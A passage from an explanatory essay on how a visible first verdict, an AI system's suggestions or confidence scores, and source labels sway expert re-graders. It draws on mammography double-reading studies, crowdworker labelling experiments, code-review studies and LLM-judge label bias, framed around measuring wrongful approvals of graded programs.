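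The final results differed as expected from the arbitration rule. After arbitration, programmes recalled 3.96% of women when the second reader was blinded and 4.16% when not. The positive predictive value was 22.1% with blinding and 20.6% without. Sensitivity was almost identical, at 82.4% and 82.6%. With a sample this large, a true difference of seven percentage points, as in the Dutch study, is very unlikely unless other differences between the centres hid it. If English second readers don't copy "normal" verdicts, blinding them would not prevent any missed cancers.

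### Whether blinding caused the English difference

If second readers copied the first verdict, that could account for the whole difference in recalls. First readers recalled about 51 women per 1,000 in the blinded group. If second readers who saw the first verdict disagreed with those recalls 5.6 percentage points less often, about 2.9 of the 51 cases would become joint recalls instead of disputes. English arbitrators seem to have cleared about three-quarters of disputed cases, so blinding should prevent about 2.2 recalls per 1,000 women, close to the observed difference of 2.0.

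Differences between the first readers could equally explain the lower recall rate with blinding. First readers also recalled fewer women when the second reader was blinded, even though they decide before the second reader and so can't see that decision.

| | Blinded | Non-blinded | Blinded divided by non-blinded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalled by the first reader | 5.09% | 5.35% | 0.95 |
| Recalled after arbitration | 3.96% | 4.16% | 0.95 |
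| Positive predictive value, first reader | 15.8% | 14.5% | 1.09 |
| Positive predictive value, after arbitration | 22.1% | 20.6% | 1.08 |

The blinded group's advantage was proportionally about as large after the first reading as at the end. Cooper and colleagues present the higher positive predictive value as a possible benefit of blinding, but they acknowledge that it might therefore only mean that centres with blinded reading had better readers or different patients. They also suggest that first readers may work differently when they know that a colleague will see their decision, or may improve with practice in a service where everybody reads independently. In that case, blinding would have contributed to the first readers' results too.

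The best evidence that blinding itself reduced recalls comes from the six centres that used both methods. Among the 179,573 women screened there, the odds of recall were about 12% lower with a blinded second reader (odds ratio 0.883, 95% credible interval 0.834 to 0.933). Comparing readings at these centres removes some of the differences between services. But the method was not assigned at random. The first reader chose in the software whether to hide their decision, and the second reader could change the setting. Readers who prefer to work blinded may also differ in how readily they recall women.

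The odds ratio of 0.923, which the study's abstract presents as the overall result, applies to 60-year-old women at their first screening. For 60-year-olds who had been screened before, it was 0.871, and almost four in five women in the study had attended before. The model therefore estimates a larger reduction for most women than the abstract reports.

The difficulty of reading a mammogram doesn't alone explain why the effect varied. The effect tended to be larger in younger women, whose denser breast tissue makes mammograms harder to read, which would fit the idea that people copy more when they are unsure. But it was smaller at first screenings, which are also harder to read because there is no earlier mammogram for comparison.

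### Later studies and partial double reading

More recent work has not settled whether blinding helps. The Scottish study by de Vries and colleagues was unlikely to find a link between reader agreement and cancer detection, because some of its 81 pairs had read as few as 118 mammograms, which would be expected to contain about one cancer, and detection rates ranged from 0 to 31 per 1,000. Researchers have also begun to study AI as one of the two readers. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (2026), the second readers saw the first reader's marks in every case, so the study can't show what blinding would have changed.

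A randomised trial could resolve much of the uncertainty. Software could hide the first verdict for a random half of the women at each centre, with the same readers and arbitrators handling both halves. Researchers would need to follow the women until the next screening, because counts of recalls and detected cancers leave out the cancers both readers missed. They could also record what the arbitrator would decide and what would have happened if every disagreement had led to a recall, to learn whether the rule for handling disagreements matters as much as the Dutch figures suggest.

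Some services don't give every mammogram to a second reader, which limits what blinding can do. The Canadian Partnership Against Cancer's *Improving ACRs* describes double-reading only the cases that the first reader is considering for recall as the most realistic option given Canada's resources. It notes that this should lower the number of recalls, whereas double-reading only the normal cases should raise it. But a second reader who receives only possible recalls already knows the first verdict, even if the software hides it, and in the English data recall was the verdict that second readers followed.

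A team that wants to measure wrongful approvals can run into the same problem. To save money, it might ask the experienced programmer to re-grade only the programs that students approved, but the programmer would soon realise that students had approved every program in the batch. Mixing in some rejected programs, in an order that gives no clues, would properly hide the students' verdicts but take extra grading time. The team would also have to decide how to handle disagreements. If every disagreement makes a program count as wrong, a suspicious programmer will produce false alarms, and if a third expert settles them, the result will depend on how readily that expert dismisses a real bug.

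## Whether machine suggestions and stated confidence sway experts

When a language model or an image-reading program grades an item first, the re-grader sees a machine's verdict instead of a colleague's. Automation bias is people's tendency to favour suggestions from automated systems. The machine may also display a confidence score, as in "malignant, 95%", which could influence an expert separately from the verdict.

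Wrong advice from a machine seems to do about as much harm as wrong advice from a person. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning, describes an experiment that gave physicians the same incorrect advice and attributed it either to an AI system or to a human expert. Their diagnostic accuracy fell by a similar amount in both cases. The clearest evidence of how strongly a machine's verdict sways experts, and which experts it sways, comes from mammography.

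### Wrong suggestions on mammograms

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with help from what they believed was an AI system. The radiologists rated each mammogram on the BI-RADS scale, where higher categories mean that cancer is more likely. The system suggested the correct category for all of the first 10 and a wrong one for 12 of the other 40.

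| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even very experienced radiologists got more than half the mammograms wrong when the suggestion was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists were also more likely than the others to follow a suggestion that was too high, averaging 4.0 on the study's measure of this bias, compared with 2.4 for the moderately experienced and 1.2 for the very experienced.

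Copying every suggestion in the main set would have given the right answer on 28 of the 40 mammograms, or 70%. The averages in the table imply that the very experienced radiologists were right on about 71% and the inexperienced ones on about 62%. The inexperienced radiologists did worse than if they had copied every suggestion because they followed most of the wrong ones and did not follow about a fifth of the right ones.

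The drop from 82.3% to 45.5% doesn't measure the harm from wrong suggestions, because the study did not compare these results with readings done without AI. The researchers acknowledged this limitation, Diagnostic Imaging reports. If the very experienced radiologists would have been right 65% of the time on their own, correct suggestions raised their accuracy by about 17 points and wrong ones lowered it by about 20. If they would have been right only 50% of the time, wrong suggestions lowered it by less than 5 points. Each radiologist's two scores also come from different mammograms, which may not have been equally difficult.

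Because the researchers invented the suggestions, they could control when the system was wrong. But a real system might make mistakes that radiologists find easier or harder to spot. Sánchez adds that the error rate of 12 in 40 is far higher than that of systems in clinical use, and that nobody's treatment depended on the readings.

The opening run of correct suggestions also gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, assuming they could tell that the suggestions were correct. Someone who initially considers every accuracy from 0% to 100% equally likely should, after ten correct suggestions in a row, put the chance that the next one is correct at 11/12, or 92%. After those ten, the system was right only 70% of the time. Some of what looks like automation bias may therefore be reasonable updating from an unrepresentative sample. A team could accidentally create the same problem by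 using a few easy examples to introduce its re-graders to a model.

### Experts using a real system

In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024), three experienced breast radiologists shared the double reading of 758 mammograms without AI, half from women with cancer, and discussed every case that either reader had flagged. After a six-week break, they repeated the process with scores from a commercial AI system and its marks on the images.

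| | Radiologists without AI | Radiologists with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women with cancer recalled, out of 379 | 307 | 284 | 261 |
| Healthy women recalled, out of 379 | 124 | 53 | 15 |

With the AI, the radiologists' results moved closer to the AI's own on both measures. Their overall accuracy improved, with the right decision for 610 women instead of 562. But they missed 39 cancers they had previously found, and found only 16 they had previously missed.

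Nearly all the changes in individual readings went from suspicious to normal. In the AI session, the first readers dropped 66 of their 321 suspicions and the second reader dropped 102 of 251, while together they added only six new ones. Of the 168 dropped suspicions, 111 were about healthy women and 57 were about women with cancer. In Cooper and colleagues' English data, by contrast, second readers followed visible recalls but not visible "normal" verdicts. This difference may only be because the radiologists in this study had many suspicions to drop, having recalled a third of the healthy women when they worked without AI.

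The first readers dropped suspicions less often when the signs of cancer were clear. They changed their minds on 8% of the mammograms with calcifications, but on 29% of those with architectural distortion, a subtler sign. This fits the evidence from exam marking that a visible verdict matters more when there is more room for doubt.

The study's design leaves some doubt about how much the AI changed the readings. The AI session always came second, and no group read the mammograms twice without AI, so some readings might have changed anyway. Two of the three radiologists also co-wrote the study. The average reading time fell from 21 to 13 seconds, perhaps because the radiologists searched less once the AI had marked the image, or only because they had seen the images before.

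The most relevant case for wrongful approvals is a cancer that the AI fails to mark, because the missing mark works like a verdict of "normal". Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten British screening readers interpreted 60 examinations with and without AI marks. On the cancers that the AI missed, their median sensitivity was 71% without AI and 39% with it. To find one of these cancers, a reader had to disagree with the AI, so the copying rate was roughly

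c = (71 − 39) / 71 = 0.45

This is similar to the 0.57 in the Dutch screening data, where the first reader was human. However, the researchers deliberately included many cases that the AI got wrong, and ten readers are too few for a precise estimate.

AI errors are rarer in ordinary screening, and following a system that is usually right can improve decisions. MASAI, a Swedish trial that Sánchez also reviews, randomly assigned about 106,000 women to AI-supported reading or standard double reading. Screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without. Interval cancers were slightly less common with AI, at 1.55 per 1,000 compared with 1.76, though this difference could be due to chance. So the risk that an AI's mistakes will mislead radiologists isn't enough reason for a screening programme to do without it. The trial can't show whether radiologists would do even better if they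 saw the AI's output only after judging for themselves.

### Risk estimates from a language model

In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026) tested 20 radiology residents, who are doctors still training in the specialty. The residents read 15 fictional breast-imaging reports that a language model had written and two radiologists had checked. Each report gave an "AI estimated malignancy risk" as a percentage, followed by a written interpretation.

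Every report had two versions, one with an estimate that matched the two radiologists' opinion and one with an estimate that contradicted it. The contradictory estimates differed from the matching ones by 33 to 80 percentage points. Each resident saw only one version of a report, gave it a BI-RADS category and recommended what to do next. Each percentage below is the share of 75 answers that were correct.

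| | Estimate matches the radiologists | Estimate contradicts them |
|---|---|---|
| Early-stage residents, category | 57.3% | 38.7% |
| Early-stage residents, recommendation | 77.3% | 45.3% |
| Advanced residents, category | 88.0% | 85.3% |
| Advanced residents, recommendation | 90.7% | 89.3% |

The wrong estimates strongly affected the early-stage residents but had almost no effect on the advanced ones. For malignant cases, where following a low estimate can mean missing a cancer, the early-stage residents' correct recommendations fell from 23 out of 25 to 12.

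Some residents apparently recognised the problem and followed the AI anyway. When the AI's estimate was wrong but residents assigned the right category, 19.4% of their recommendations still followed the AI. This looks more like deference than anchoring, since they assessed the findings correctly but still chose the wrong action.

Surprisingly, advanced residents resisted wrong estimates much better than Dratsch and colleagues' very experienced radiologists resisted wrong categories. The difference in tasks may explain this. A written report already describes the abnormality, so someone who knows the rules can check the estimate against the description, whereas a radiologist reading a mammogram has to find and interpret the abnormality first. The wrong estimates were also far from the right ones, and the advanced residents noticed, giving them a median trust rating of 1 out of 5, compared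 with 3 from the early-stage residents. The study had only ten people in each group and used an unsupervised online form, so it is weak evidence that advanced training protects against a machine's mistakes.

Fully qualified physicians can be misled by a language model too. In a randomised trial that Sánchez reviews, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI could consult a model's suggestions on six written cases. Those given suggestions with deliberate errors in three of the cases reasoned less accurately. The course didn't eliminate this effect, but the trial doesn't show whether it reduced it, because every participant had taken the course.

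Physicians can also make too little use of a good model. In another trial in the same review, 50 physicians worked through difficult cases with or without access to GPT-4. Their median scores were 76% with the model and 74% without it, while the model alone scored 92%. Nobody tested why, but the physicians may have asked it poor questions or dismissed correct answers that contradicted their first impressions. They had to consult the model themselves, while the radiologists in the mammography experiments had a verdict already on the screen, which is harder to ignore.

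### Separating confidence from the verdict

A risk estimate combines a verdict with a confidence. A 90% risk of cancer means "probably cancer" and a 10% risk means "probably not", both with the same confidence. Risks of 60% and 90% give the same verdict with different confidence. In Dusunceli Atman and colleagues' study, the wrong estimates always fell in a different risk band from the right ones, and the written interpretation changed with the number. The results therefore show the effect of the whole message, not how much of it came from the percentage.

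To isolate the effect of stated confidence, researchers need to hold the verdict fixed. They could show the same mammogram to four groups of radiologists, with "malignant, 60%" for the first group, "malignant, 95%" for the second, "malignant" without a number for the third, and no verdict for the fourth. Comparing the first two groups would show the effect of the stated confidence, and comparing the last two would show the effect of the verdict. If researchers assigned the percentages at random, they could attribute greater agreement at 95% than at 60% to the number.

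Experts who respond to a number are not necessarily biased. Suppose that a model grades equal numbers of correct and wrong programs and that its stated confidence is calibrated, which means that it is right on 95% of the programs where it displays 95%. The programmer who starts with a 60% chance that a program is wrong, or odds of 1.5, should respond very differently to these two verdicts:

- "Correct, 95%" divides the odds by 0.95/0.05 = 19, which leaves a 7% chance that the program is wrong.
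- "Correct, 60%" divides them by 0.60/0.40 = 1.5, which leaves a 50% chance.

This assumes that the model and the programmer make their mistakes independently. If the model displays 95% but is right only 60% of the time, the programmer should treat the first verdict like the second. A re-grader can't tell from the number whether it is calibrated, so a team should check it against items with known answers before displaying it.

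A score can also be accurate in one setting and misleading in another. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues' AI used a threshold chosen for ordinary screening, but half of the women in their study had cancer. Of the 482 mammograms that the AI did not flag, 118 (24%) came from women with cancer. If it performed equally well in a population with nine cancers per 1,000 women, only about 0.3% of unflagged mammograms would come from women with cancer. Nobody told the radiologists how common cancer was in the study, so they could not know that a low score was much less reassuring than usual. Confidence scores from a model tested on ordinary programs could similarly mislead a programmer who receives a batch selected for its difficult ones.

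Researchers disagree about whether displaying confidence would help. Dratsch suggested to the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) that showing the probability of each output could help reduce automation bias. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports that another group of mammography researchers worries that radiologists may give an AI's confidence too much weight when the image is ambiguous. Both are suggestions rather than results. I would favour Dratsch's suggestion only if the numbers are calibrated, because a low percentage can prompt the expert to look again, but an inflated one makes a wrong verdict more convincing.

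A machine's output can also change how confident an expert is. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (Cîrlig, Olaru and colleagues, 2026), ten radiology residents read 112 mammography examinations, then reassessed them four weeks later while seeing an AI system's output and their own earlier answers. The residents changed the category in 9.7% of readings and their confidence in 19.2%. According to Dusunceli Atman and colleagues, when only the confidence changed, residents attributed the change to trust in the AI 83.4% of the time, rather than to something they had overlooked in the image.

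No group reassessed the images without AI, so some of these changes may have come from looking a second time. But if agreement with a machine makes re-graders more confident without new evidence from the item, their confidence is a poor guide to which labels need another check.

### Label suggestions for crowdworkers

The experiments on label suggestions in machine learning are much larger, but they tested crowdworkers, who do short online tasks for pay, rather than experts. For *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) recruited 410 crowdworkers to label quotes from community conversations. In the main experiment, the quotes came from discussions in New York about COVID-19 and vaccines, and the labels recorded themes such as mistrust or wanting to get back to normal. Five people labelled each quote, and a label counted if at least three chose it.

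Without help, crowdworkers chose about 40% of the labels that GPT-4 had assigned. When other crowdworkers saw GPT-4's labels as suggestions, they chose between 81% and 87% of them, depending on how the screen presented the suggestions. The share of GPT-4's labels that the crowd rejected thus fell by roughly 70% to 80%, a copying rate of 0.7 to 0.8. Crowdworkers who saw suggestions failed attention checks no more often than those who didn't, so they weren't obviously careless. They also didn't work faster, although they had to answer an extra question about the suggestions.

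The suggestions also made the model look much better. Schroeder and colleagues scored GPT-4 with F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that penalises both wrongly added and missed labels. GPT-4 scored 0.47 against the unaided crowd's labels and 0.79 against the labels of people who had seen its suggestions. In the same comparison, the score for Llama, another language model, rose from 0.44 to 0.79. The scores rose because the models' suggestions had changed the gold labels used to score them, not because the models had improved.

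Conclusions about the conversations also changed. The unaided crowd found 4 quotes in which people based vaccine decisions on data, while the crowd that saw GPT-4's suggestions found 19. These labels require interpretation, so GPT-4 may sometimes have identified a theme that the unaided crowd missed.

Schroeder and colleagues say that domain experts might resist the suggestions better than their participants did, and leave that question for later research. The mammography results suggest that experts would still follow some suggestions, though probably fewer.

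*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) tested which features of a review task affect how people respond to suggestions. Each of its 2,784 crowdworkers checked ten values that an AI had supposedly extracted from tables of companies' greenhouse gas emissions. The values had correct answers, and the researchers had planted the errors. Because everyone saw suggestions, the experiment shows how the task affects people's responses to them, but not how many mistakes the suggestions cause.

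Some participants only had to mark a wrong value as incorrect, while others also had to enter the right one. The second group made fewer corrections and accepted more wrong suggestions. Their accuracy was no lower, because they also rejected fewer correct suggestions. The result still matters to a team that cares mainly about wrongful approvals, since an extra task for rejections makes approval easier. If the programmer has to write a failing test to reject a program but only has to press a button to approve it, some wrong programs will probably pass for that reason alone. Asking for a written reason for both approvals and rejections would make the effort more equal.

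Beck and colleagues also varied whether the first three suggestions were all right or all wrong, but this made no meaningful difference to how participants handled the other seven. The opening run in Dratsch and colleagues' experiment may still have mattered, because it had ten suggestions rather than three, and participants in Beck and colleagues' study who missed the early errors had no reason to become suspicious. Offering a bonus to the most accurate 10% didn't help.

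Participants caught 82% of wrong digits, but only 31% of the errors that required understanding the rules for what counts as a company's emissions. Expertise should help with the second kind, which is a reason to expect experts to do better than these crowdworkers. Participants with a more negative attitude to AI were more accurate because they accepted fewer wrong suggestions, though they also rejected more correct ones.

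### Why similar agreement doesn't show that labels stayed the same

Teams sometimes check whether suggestions are safe by comparing how well annotators agree with and without them. In a 2026 check of hate-speech labels, agreement was 0.59 with suggestions and 0.57 without. But suggestions can shift everyone's labels in the same way without changing how much annotators agree, so the similar scores don't show that the suggestions had little effect.

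Suppose two annotators label 100 posts without hints. Both call 25 posts hateful and 55 harmless, and they disagree on the other 20, so Cohen's kappa is about 0.56. Now suppose they get hints from a model that misses sarcasm and reacts to any offensive word. Both follow the hints and switch 10 sarcastic posts from hateful to harmless, and 10 other posts from harmless to hateful because those posts quote an insult. They still agree on 25 hateful posts and 55 harmless ones, so kappa is the same, although both have changed their labels on 20 posts.

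Shared suggestions can also inflate agreement, just as a visible first verdict does. In Schroeder and colleagues' experiment, all five annotators chose 8% of GPT-4's labels without help, but 38% when the screen highlighted them in advance. Beck and colleagues warn that agreement can overstate quality for this reason. They also cite earlier research in which people's errors were more systematic when they corrected suggestions than when they labelled from scratch. Adding annotators who see the same suggestions won't remove such errors.

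A team can test whether hints change labels by showing the hints to a random half of its annotators and comparing the two halves' labels on the same posts. If the annotators who saw hints choose the hinted label more often, the hints have influenced them, regardless of whether agreement changed. Checking a sample against labels from experts who saw no hints would then show whether the influence made the labels better or worse.

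## Whether knowing the source changes the grade

A team can show a re-grader the first verdict without saying who gave it, or reveal who wrote the work without showing the verdict. The source may influence the grade in either case.

### Telling the second reader who read first

In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues used mammograms from 220 women, 85 of whom had cancer. Four radiologists each reviewed all 220 cases as second readers, with a first reader's marks on the images. For each case, the researchers randomly chose whether the marks came from an AI system or from one of five other radiologists. Separately, they randomised whether the second reader was told the source. They displayed all the marks as plain boxes so that drawing style would not reveal it. The second readers could accept or dismiss the marks,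 or add their own.

Second readers' correction rate was 19.1% when they knew the source and 13.6% when they did not (p = 0.029). The odds of a correct final decision were also 1.42 times as high when they knew the source (95% confidence interval 1.14 to 1.78), so they weren't just disagreeing more. After adjustment for whether the first reading was correct, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high when the AI had read first (odds ratio 2.14, 1.45 to 3.15). Sossavi and colleagues conclude that second readers overturned the AI's errors more readily than a colleague's.

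This did not fully make up for the AI's extra false alarms. The AI alone judged 74.0% of breasts correctly, and the human first readers judged 84.5% correctly. After the second reading, the figures were 80.8% and 85.0%.

The second readers could reasonably be harder on the AI. It found about as many cancers as the human first readers, but it cleared only 71.5% of healthy breasts, while they cleared 84.5%. A mark from the AI therefore multiplies the odds of cancer by 0.836/0.285, or about 2.9, and a mark from a radiologist multiplies them by about 5.4. The second readers had received a summary of the AI's performance and its common errors, so they had good reason to dismiss its marks more often.

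### Problems with the disclosure result

The figures of 19.1% and 13.6% are probably the shares of all cases in which the second reader corrected something. They fit 84 and 60 out of 440, which is half of the 880 cases that the four second readers went through, and these counts also reproduce the reported p-value. The percentages can't be shares of the first readers' errors, because second readers corrected 48% of those (213 of the 446 in the study's table of outcomes).

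The comparison is still informative because randomisation should have given both groups a similar number of errors. If the 213 corrections split in the same proportion, second readers corrected roughly 56% of errors when they knew the source and 40% when they did not. However, the table is hard to reconcile with the other results, because it implies that the first readers were right about 75% of the time, whereas an even mix of the AI and the radiologists should be right about 79% of the time.

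The paper is also inconsistent about what the second readers learned. According to the abstract, the increase came from telling them that the first reader was an AI, but the results section gives the same figures for knowing the first reader's identity, whether AI or human. The total of 440 fits the second description. So the result doesn't show that the AI label in particular made radiologists more critical, because learning that a colleague had read the case may also have had some effect.

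The odds ratio of about 2 may reflect the AI's errors more than its name. Second readers corrected 63% of the AI's false alarms over benign macrocalcifications (coarse calcium deposits), but only 21% of those over benign masses. If the AI's typical mistakes are easier to recognise than a radiologist's, second readers will overturn more of them even without knowing who made them. If second readers distrust the name, the gap between AI and human first readers should be wider when the source is disclosed, but the paper doesn't report that comparison.

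Second readers dismissed 13 cancers that the AI had correctly marked, and none that a radiologist had correctly marked. Six of the 13 dismissals happened while the source was hidden, which suggests that the name wasn't decisive. Either the AI's correct marks were less convincing, or the second readers could tell which marks were the AI's. They weren't asked to guess the source, so it's unclear whether they could.

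The study did not measure the pull of the verdict itself, and the team included staff of the company that makes the AI.

### When arbitrators know that a recall came from AI

Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) could not hide the source of the earlier opinions in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*. They took the records of 45,602 women from two London screening centres and replaced the second reader's decision with that of an AI system made by Google. Twenty-two readers then worked in pairs to arbitrate 8,732 cases. The earlier opinions came from two people in some cases and from one person and the AI in the others.

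The arbitrators looked at the mammograms before seeing the earlier opinions, but they didn't record a decision in between. They always knew which opinions came from the AI, because the human opinions were on paper and the AI's marks were on the images. Warren and colleagues acknowledge that this may have introduced bias, but point out that arbitrators in a real service would know too. Only one of the 22 arbitrators had used AI before.

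The table shows the share of women whom at least one of the two readers wanted to recall, and the share still recalled after arbitration. "Later" cancers are interval cancers and cancers found at the next screening round.

| | Human second reader, before | Human second reader, after | AI second reader, before | AI second reader, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at this screening (352) | 100% | 92.6% | 99.1% | 92.3% |
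| Later cancers (371) | 13.7% | 5.7% | 33.4% | 8.4% |
| Women without cancer (44,879) | 8.7% | 3.5% | 11.8% | 3.2% |

Before arbitration, it seemed the AI could help find many cancers years earlier. With the AI as second reader, at least one reader flagged 124 of the 371 later cancers, compared with 51 when both readers were human. Arbitrators kept only 31 of the 124 (25%) and 21 of the 51 (41%). Altogether, they overruled the AI on 93 cancers it had flagged: 13 found at that screening, 28 interval cancers and 52 found in the next round.

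This could be prejudice against the AI, but the arbitrators also correctly overruled 2,307 of its 3,124 false alarms. When the AI was the second reader, they kept 27% of all false alarms, compared with 40% when both readers were human. They kept almost the same shares of the later cancers, which suggests that they could hardly tell those cancers from harmless findings, whether the AI or a human had flagged them.

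The disputed cases also differed between the two groups. When both readers were human, a case went to arbitration only if a trained person had seen something suspicious. The AI sent many cases that no person had flagged, which is why its group had 5,283 arbitrations, compared with 3,449 in the other group. The researchers knew the location of 84 of the 93 overruled cancers, and the AI had marked the wrong place in 36 of those 84. An arbitrator who sees healthy tissue in the marked area has good reason to dismiss the mark, even though the woman has cancer elsewhere.

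Arbitrators also sometimes had more information than the AI. Three-quarters of the 93 cases came with earlier mammograms, compared with about half of all arbitrated cases in the AI group. The AI didn't use these images, but an arbitrator could see from them that a suspicious area had looked the same three years before.

*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* shows that cases flagged only by an AI can be much weaker. Consensus meetings recalled 689 of the 1,403 women whom radiologists had flagged (49%), but only 149 of the 861 whom the AI alone had flagged (17%). Of the women recalled, 105 in the first group (15.2%) and 10 in the second (6.7%) had cancer. If the meetings had held the AI to a stricter standard, the rate should have been higher in the second group. These are averages, so the meetings may still have treated some borderline AI cases too harshly, and the figures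 leave out any cancers among the women they dismissed.

### Identical work under different labels

To isolate the effect of the source, researchers need to show experts the same work and vary only the label. *Do as AI say* gave physicians chest X-rays with diagnostic advice, all of it produced by human experts but some of it labeled as coming from an AI. Radiologists rated the advice lower when it had the AI label, while physicians with less expertise in the task did not. This seems to be the experiment in Sánchez's review, in which wrong advice did similar harm under either label. Rating AI advice lower apparently didn't stop radiologists from following it when it was wrong.

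*Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* reports the opposite preference in a similar experiment. Physicians rated advice higher when it appeared to come from an AI than from a radiologist. All the advice was correct, so the experiment didn't test whether the label affects how often physicians accept mistakes. Together, the two experiments suggest that experts have no fixed attitude to AI advice, and that their ratings of its quality don't reliably predict how they will use it.

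*The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions* (Singh, Sovrano and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment most relevant to the programmer. In it, 385 developers reviewed a code change and accepted or rejected a proposed revision, which was either correct or incorrect and had either a human or an AI label. The label had no statistically supported effect on their decisions, but the complexity of the code did, with developers accepting more incorrect revisions when the code was complex. The result doesn't rule out a small effect of the label, but it suggests that a team worried about wrongful approvals should be more wary of complex code than of the label.

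Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Plausible Is Not Enough*, summarise two smaller experiments with students. In a 2020 experiment by Huang and colleagues, 37 students accepted code changes slightly less often when the label attributed them to a machine, in this case an automated repair tool that predates today's language models. In a 2024 study by Tang and colleagues, 28 students checked and repaired code from a language model. Those who knew its source put more effort into some kinds of checking and performed better.

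The second result favours disclosure, because the label prompted students to test the code instead of just lowering their opinion of it. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) relies on the same study to recommend labelling machine-written code where people review it, but warns that a label doesn't show that code is defective and doesn't verify anything.

### Swapping the names of models

Nobody seems to have tested human experts by swapping the names of language models. In the closest experiment with people, *The human-authorship halo*, Haverals and Martin (2025) showed 556 participants pairs of passages, one by the French writer Raymond Queneau in translation and one by GPT-4, and asked which better matched a given style.

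| Labels on the passages | Share choosing GPT-4's passage |
|---|---|
| None | 55.3% |
| True | 47.8% |
| Swapped | 61.5% |

Swapping the labels changed the result by 13.7 percentage points, enough to turn a slight preference for Queneau's passages into a clear preference for GPT-4's. The labels contrasted a named author with a named model, so Queneau's reputation may explain part of the effect. Follow-up experiments with neutral labels found a similar effect but tested only AI judges. Style is also a matter of taste, whereas a programmer who can run tests has less reason to rely on a name.

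Other experiments with non-experts also found that labels affect judgments. *Algorithm Aversion Towards AI-Generated Multiple-Choice Questions* found that students rated exam questions slightly lower when they were labeled "ChatGPT-generated". In *Label Over Logic?* (2026), the stated source of a written comment changed how much people trusted it and how highly they rated it, and familiarity with AI didn't seem to protect people from this effect.

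Source labels influence language models that act as graders even more. In Haverals and Martin's experiment, swapping the labels changed the choices of 13 AI models by 34.3 points. *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (2025) swapped the names of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, and Gemini's preference for text labelled "Claude" rose from 11% to 51%. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), labels changed the scores of identical research proposals, while real authorship made no significant difference. The direction of the change depended on the criterion, so a team can't correct for the bias by adding a fixed number of points.

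### What code reviewers report

Surveys suggest more distrust than the experiment by Singh and colleagues does. Rahman and colleagues asked 239 practitioners in 31 countries the same questions about human-written and AI-written pull requests (proposed changes to shared code). About 65% said they initially trusted the AI-written ones less, and 61% said they required more evidence before approving them.

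| What reviewers reported | Human-written | AI-written |
|---|---|---|
| Would withhold approval if doubts remained | 19.4% | 43.9% |
| Own reasoning through critical cases is sufficient evidence | 28.5% | 55.2% |
| Unclear ownership is a reason to pause the review | 14.6% | 29.3% |

These are self-reports, and the dermatopathology trial showed that experts can misjudge what influences them. People with strong opinions about AI may also have been more likely to take part. But the survey and the experiment can both be right, because Singh and colleagues changed only the label on identical code, while reviewers answering the survey may have pictured a large change that nobody involved could explain. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), by the survey team and apparently based on the same respondents, supports this explanation. Reviewers said they did not reject code simply because an AI wrote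 it. They wanted a limited scope, evidence of testing and a person who would take responsibility for the code.

Such extra caution is sensible when deciding whether to merge a change, but it can distort a comparison between sources. Suppose two models each get 20 programs out of 100 wrong, and re-graders catch all of these errors. If the re-graders also wrongly reject 5% of the correct programs from a model they trust and 10% of those from a model they distrust, they will report error rates of 24% and 28%, a difference due only to the models' names. A team that compares models, or one model before and after training, should therefore hide the source from the re-graders.

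### How style reveals the source

Graders may recognize the source of an answer even when its name is removed. In *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, three evaluators compared answers by physicians and by ChatGPT to questions about medication. They were not told who had written which answer, but all three could reliably tell, which the researchers call "de facto unblinding". The researchers suspect that the evaluators' experience with chatbots helped, and note that an earlier study found ChatGPT's answers to be much longer. The evaluators also co-wrote the paper, so they may have known more about what to expect than an outside expert would.

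Recognition is less reliable elsewhere. In *Detecting Artificial Intelligence–Generated Versus Human-Written Medical Student Essays*, experts in medicine and the humanities identified authorship correctly in 48 of 69 attempts (70%), compared with about half expected from guessing. Code may be harder still, since the students in Tang and colleagues' study could not reliably recognise machine-written fragments without help.

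A suspicion about the source can affect the grade even when it is wrong. Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests*, collected 1,786 pull requests that the maintainers of open-source projects had marked as low-quality AI output. Contributors had disclosed using AI in only 14% of them. Some maintainers gave concrete reasons, such as a failed build, while others wrote little more than "looks AI to me". Nobody knows how many of these guesses were wrong, but a person whose code resembles a model's could lose a fair review.

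A team can make the source harder to recognize by giving all the programs the same formatting and removing comments that mention a tool. It could also have one model rewrite every text in a uniform style. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* used a model that wasn't among the judges to reduce differences in style. But these changes can remove what the re-grader is supposed to assess. If readability counts towards the grade, removing a program's comments changes the work being graded.

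### Testing whether the source stayed hidden

Anyone who hides the source, as the AI evaluation organisation METR did with software maintainers, can check afterwards whether the graders guessed it. The biostatistician Heejung Bang and colleagues devised an index for this purpose in clinical trials. Participants say which group they think they were in or answer "don't know", and

blinding index = (right guesses − wrong guesses) / all answers

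Suppose re-graders say whether a person or a model wrote each of 100 programs that in fact came from a model. They are right about 60, wrong about 25, and answer "don't know" for 15. The index is

(60 − 25) / 100 = 0.35

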